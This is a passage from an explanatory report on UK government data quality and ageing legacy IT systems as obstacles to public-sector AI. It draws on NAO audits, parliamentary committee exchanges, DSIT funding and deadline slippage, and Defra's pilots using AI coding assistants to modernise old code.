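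In early 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) started converting data.gov.uk, the government's open data website since 2010, into the National Data Library, according to its *About the National Data Library*. The service currently combines some new pages with the site's directory. It is meant to become a single gateway to high-quality public data. This would help people find data that anyone may use, but it would not give one department the kind of access to another's personal records that DWP needed from HMRC.

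GDS has also tried to get around that problem with synthetic datasets, which imitate real records without describing real people. A notice on Contracts Finder (2026), the government's website for public contracts, records a £52,500 contract for such datasets, partly for the library. The contract ran for about six weeks, until the end of March 2026. Synthetic data lets developers experiment with AI without seeing personal details, but a caseworker dealing with a claim still needs the real record.

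### Finance data in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits of spending data show that poor data is still a problem in government. WiredGov's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* (2025) summarises an NAO report from that September, which found that departments knew the total cost of running their services, but some did not know in detail where costs were high because staff had to work around poor data and inflexible systems. WiredGov also reported that in December the Public Accounts Committee blamed the problem partly on a lack of common data standards and criticised the lack of urgency and clear leadership.

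In June 2026 the National Audit Office examined the Government Finance Function, a network of more than 9,000 finance staff across government. It found that data would have to improve "dramatically" before departments could get the full benefit of their new finance systems and the AI built into them.

The main difficulty in finance had become adopting standards rather than creating them. The network had created a common set of accounting codes that could allow powerful analysis of spending across government, but departments had no timetable for adopting them because some had moved to new systems before the codes were ready. The network had also led work on shared standards for finance, purchasing and human resources, but the purchasing specialists largely opted out and those in human resources had not got beyond the design stage. Finance was well ahead of the other professions in standardising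 its data, so AI tools that combine spending data with staffing or contract data will probably face worse problems than those that use finance data alone.

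## Outdated IT systems

Much of the data that AI projects need sits in outdated computer systems, which officials call legacy systems. DSIT's broad definition, which the Public Accounts Committee quoted in 2025, counts a system as legacy if the product has reached the end of its life, the supplier no longer supports it, nobody can update it, it is no longer cost-effective, or its risks are otherwise too high. An old system that still meets modern needs would not qualify. DSIT estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024.

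### How an old system holds back AI

Departments built many of these systems to support a single activity, so the data in them is hard to use for anything else. The National Audit Office's *Modernising ageing digital services* (2022), an audit of the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), described this as a problem across government. The systems were also expensive to run, and staff needed extra processes to work around their limitations.

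The first problem an AI project has with legacy IT is usually getting the data out. Modern systems tend to have an interface that lets other software request records, but an old system may have none, so somebody has to export the data by hand or pay the supplier to build a connection. In March 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would get usable data out of legacy systems for AI. DSIT replied in *Civil Service* (2025) that ministers were encouraging departments to explore all their existing datasets and that officials were still scoping further work on data quality.

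Manual workarounds can leave an AI tool with incomplete information. If staff keep part of a case in a spreadsheet because the main system has no field for it, a tool connected only to the main system will miss that part. Workarounds also reduce the time a tool can save. A tool might read a claimant's letter and draft a decision in a minute, but a caseworker may still have to look the claimant up in one system and retype the decision into another.

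In 2024, the National Audit Office (NAO) listed non-standard design, back-office inefficiency and manual workarounds as problems with government IT, and warned that AI tools built on such systems could deliver only part of their potential. Non-standard design matters most when a department wants to reuse a tool that works elsewhere, because the tool may need new connections for each system. The NAO added that departments need to understand their systems, and what depends on them, before deciding what to change or build. This is harder when the contractors who knew a system have left.

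Old systems also cost around 40% more to maintain than modern alternatives, according to *ICT* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Every organisation profiled in DSIT's January 2025 review said it lacked the funding to manage legacy technology properly, and most said budgets favoured new programmes over continuous improvement. An AI pilot is a new programme, so a department may find it easier to get money for the pilot than for repairing the system the pilot depends on.

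The NAO's argument applies less to standalone tools, such as one that summarises an uploaded document. Old IT matters much more when AI has to read live records, update them or take over several steps of a process, and the largest savings the government hopes for depend on such uses.

### Why the survey hardly registered the problem

In the NAO's 2023 survey, 40% of the 87 bodies agreed that their digital infrastructure was insufficient for AI, and 47% disagreed. Thirty-nine per cent said central support with building AI infrastructure was very important, 41% said it was somewhat important, and 20% said it was not important, the highest "not important" share for any of the eleven kinds of support.

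The 2024 report concludes that old IT was a fundamental barrier, but it has only two paragraphs specifically on legacy IT. These rely on the government's own account of the problem and on the NAO's 2023 audit of digital transformation. In the case studies, bodies that had tried AI stressed that their plans might not be feasible unless they fitted with wider programmes to modernise IT. None of this evidence measured how many AI projects old systems had delayed or stopped.

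The gap between the survey and the conclusion has several possible explanations, none of which the NAO tested. The question did not mention legacy systems, and some respondents may have taken "digital infrastructure" to mean computing power. The government had announced more than £1.5 billion for computing power since the 2023 Budget, mainly to support research. A department with plenty of cloud computing could reasonably say its infrastructure was sufficient even if its main records were in a system from the 1980s.

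Early AI projects were also modest. Of the 32 bodies with AI in use, 28 expected it to improve the quality of existing services, and only five expected it to substantially redesign or transform a service. Among the 61 bodies piloting or planning AI, 22 aimed for that kind of change. If those projects went ahead, more bodies probably ran into the limits of their old systems after the survey than before it.

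The survey also gave every body equal weight, so a large department with old benefits systems counted the same as a small agency that had recently replaced its IT. Because legacy technology is unevenly spread, most bodies could be right that their infrastructure was adequate while the services that affect the most people still had a serious problem. But the simplest reading, that old IT was not yet stopping most bodies from using AI, remains plausible for 2023.

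### Earlier audits and promises

There is stronger evidence that legacy systems harm public services in general. In its 2022 audit of Defra, the NAO said that old technology posed some of the greatest risks to the department's services, as it did in most departments. One of these services helps businesses move food and animals from Great Britain to Northern Ireland, so a failure could quickly affect trade.

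The government had already committed £2.6 billion to cyber security and legacy IT over the 2021 spending review period, in its reply to an earlier Public Accounts Committee report on digital change. CDDO was to agree a common method for identifying the riskiest systems, and hoped ministerial departments would be using it by the end of 2022. It would then agree repair plans with the departments and check progress with the Treasury every quarter.

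In March 2023 the NAO reported that CDDO expected to have agreed plans for the riskiest systems by 2025, and that fully dealing with legacy systems would take longer. That September the Public Accounts Committee credited CDDO with securing £4 billion of extra funding for digital transformation and making progress on legacy systems, but said many challenges remained. The NAO's 2024 report on AI repeated the 2025 expectation and added an argument about how old systems would affect AI, but gave little new evidence about the systems themselves.

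### How departments score the risk

Departments assess their own systems using a common method, the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework, described in the Government Digital Service's *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework* (2023). The method is qualitative, so scores reflect officials' judgement of how likely problems are and how severe they would be, rather than measured failures. Government calls the systems with the highest risk "red-rated".

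In February 2026 DSIT sent the Public Accounts Committee data on systems that scored above 3 for likelihood, with severity ratings on seven dimensions. It asked the committee to keep the data confidential for security reasons. A public list of the government's weakest systems would help attackers, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether departments are fixing the systems.

The government had promised that all 72 red-rated systems in its 2022–2025 roadmap would have remediation plans to replace, upgrade or otherwise make them safe. In January 2025 DSIT told the committee that 21 of the 72 still had no money for this work. That is 29%, close to the 28% in DSIT's review published the same month. The estimated share of all central government systems that are legacy is also 28%, but this is a separate figure. The figures do not show how many of the other 51 red-rated systems departments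 had fixed.

The estimate for all systems is uncertain because records are poor. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice tracked their legacy technology, but most public sector organisations had no full register of it. In a parliamentary session, the chair of a Commons committee cited estimates from the review that between 10% and 60% of systems were legacy.

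The figures are also old. In DSIT's *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer from April, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that in 2025 DSIT had suspended reporting under the framework because it burdened departments. As a result, the government could not give a full account of which systems departments had repaired or shut down. Ministers were still using the 28% figure in June 2026, though by then they said "at least 28%".

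### Why the scores cannot set priorities for AI

The committee ran into these gaps when it tried to get the government to choose which systems to tackle first. In a December 2025 report on the costs of government services, it recommended that DSIT prioritise its investigation of legacy systems within six months. DSIT did not commit to this, and in April 2026 the committee's chair wrote to ask why.

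In the *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (21 May 2026), Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, said the 2024 data was not good enough for a government-wide list. It was incomplete and left out the NHS, the police and local councils. Nobody had updated it to show which systems departments had since repaired or which had deteriorated. Mian also said that severity scores did not reliably show where manual workarounds, duplicated work and other inefficiencies were greatest.

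This last point matters more for AI than for security. A well-protected system may be given a low priority under the scores even if it makes useful data hard to extract or forces staff to retype records. DSIT had told the committee in January 2025 that it wanted to start with the systems that held the most valuable data and those most vulnerable to attack. The scores are of some use for finding the vulnerable systems but may be little help in finding those with valuable data. DSIT's alternative was to ask departments for their own modernisation priorities through its regular reviews of their digital work. Departments know their own systems best, but this process could miss a system that causes more trouble for other departments than for its owner.

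### Repair money and missed deadlines

DSIT told the committee in January 2025 that departments had too often spent money meant for fixing old systems on other things. It planned to examine departments' funding bids with the Treasury, track what they received, and test a form of funding for continuous improvement. Officials also warned that there was no quick solution and they needed a better grip on the problem.

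Moving to the cloud does not easily solve the problem of legacy IT, although DSIT saw cloud services as a way for departments to stop running large data centres. The Cabinet Office told the committee that many legacy systems already ran on a very small number of cloud providers, and that departments would struggle to leave some of those providers until they had fixed the systems.

In its March 2025 report on AI, the committee gave DSIT six months to explain publicly how it would do three things about legacy technology:

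- prioritise the highest-risk systems and make sure there was money to fix them
- measure what it would cost to deal with legacy technology, and what it would cost to leave it alone
- track the money for repairs and act where progress was slow

The government agreed, but gave itself until January 2026 for the second and third. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the government had postponed the third to May 2026. It also reported that GDS and the Treasury were monitoring departments' spending and would step in if necessary. On 18 May 2026 DSIT moved both deadlines to autumn 2026, saying it had needed time to put enough staff and other resources in place for the work on costs. Departments would have to report every six months on what they had achieved with the money for cyber security and legacy systems.

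The Government Digital Service also delayed its plan to collect better data. Its *Understanding our digital systems*, part of the government's digital roadmap, gives autumn 2026 instead of June as the date for a new approach to recording legacy technology. The team responsible was not fully in place when the government published the roadmap in January. An action plan due later in the year was to include the costs of old systems and targets for fixing them, but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

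The delay in measuring costs makes it harder for departments to decide whether to replace a system. They need to compare the price of a replacement with the cost of keeping the old system, including the time staff lose to workarounds and the AI projects that cannot go ahead. Without those figures, replacement looks like pure expense. Baroness Lloyd said the government had allocated £20 billion to digital priorities, including legacy systems, but the figure does not show how much is for those systems.

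Some modernisation work has continued. According to the Government Digital Service's *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*, the Department for Work and Pensions agreed a plan in June 2025 to modernise its priority benefits and pension services. The roadmap's broader goal is that "most critical public services" will no longer depend on outdated technology. The quoted phrase could mean the majority of critical services or only the most critical ones, and the two readings could differ by a great many systems.

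### Using AI to repair old systems

AI may itself make old systems cheaper to fix. A programmer who takes over an old system often has to work out what the code does before changing it, because the documentation is missing or wrong. AI coding assistants can explain old code, translate it into a newer language and write tests for the result. The Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (September 2025) said GDS would look at testing such tools on legacy systems.

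DSIT piloted AI tools for work on old code with Defra. According to Mian's letter of 21 May 2026, the tools completed nine months of work in four weeks. Once Defra's teams had learned to use them, they carried on without DSIT's help, and Defra later started its own programme for legacy applications. DSIT extended the pilots to four more public sector organisations.

The result is promising, but the nine months must be an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, since Defra had no reason to do the same repairs twice. One pilot also cannot show how well the tools would work on a system that pays millions of pensions. Besides writing code, a department replacing such a system has to move its records without losing any, run the new version alongside the old one to check that their results match, and change the way its staff work.

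Defra also met some practical obstacles. Its *Lessons Learned*, notes from the department's project to modernise legacy systems with AI, records that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had trouble reading PowerPoint slides that showed how screens should look. The team solved this by turning the slides into images. Defra has put lessons like this into a playbook for its staff, which could spare other teams the same problems.

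If the results hold up elsewhere, the NAO's argument will need some adjustment. In 2024 the NAO treated repairing old systems as slow work needed to support AI adoption. With good coding tools, a department could first use AI to repair those systems and then build further AI services on them. It would still need developers to check the changes, money to deploy them, and a decision about which systems to repair first.

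### A taskforce for modernisation

In May 2026 the think tank Re:State called for a central Digital Modernisation Taskforce to push this work forward and make officials take the risks of obsolete IT seriously (Ganesharatnam and Hill, 2026, *From legacy to leadership*). Re:State also said that government still too often treats digital spending as the cost of a separate programme rather than as investment in national infrastructure, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (2026).

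The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named legacy systems as one of four barriers in its June 2026 report on digital government. It said that outdated, insecure systems were common across the public sector and made it harder to improve software, maintain hardware and connect services. The committee warned that leaving these systems separate from one another would hold back the government's digital plans and put people's data at growing risk. It was concerned with the whole digital programme, including a planned digital ID, so its report supports the NAO's general diagnosis more directly than the NAO's claim about AI.

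UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government, in its October reply, agreed that work on legacy systems needed strong coordination and promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for setting up a dedicated modernisation taskforce. The government also said it could not publish annual figures for departments' spending on digital transformation because its existing financial systems did not allow it. Without these figures, a taskforce would struggle to tell whether departments were spending enough on repairing legacy systems.

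The committee, by then called the Science and Technology Committee, welcomed other parts of the reply but complained that the government had not explained who would lead its digital work. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said the closure of DSIT had made that concern more urgent. In early December 2026 the government did not appear to have published the plan for the taskforce, though it still had a few weeks to meet its deadline.
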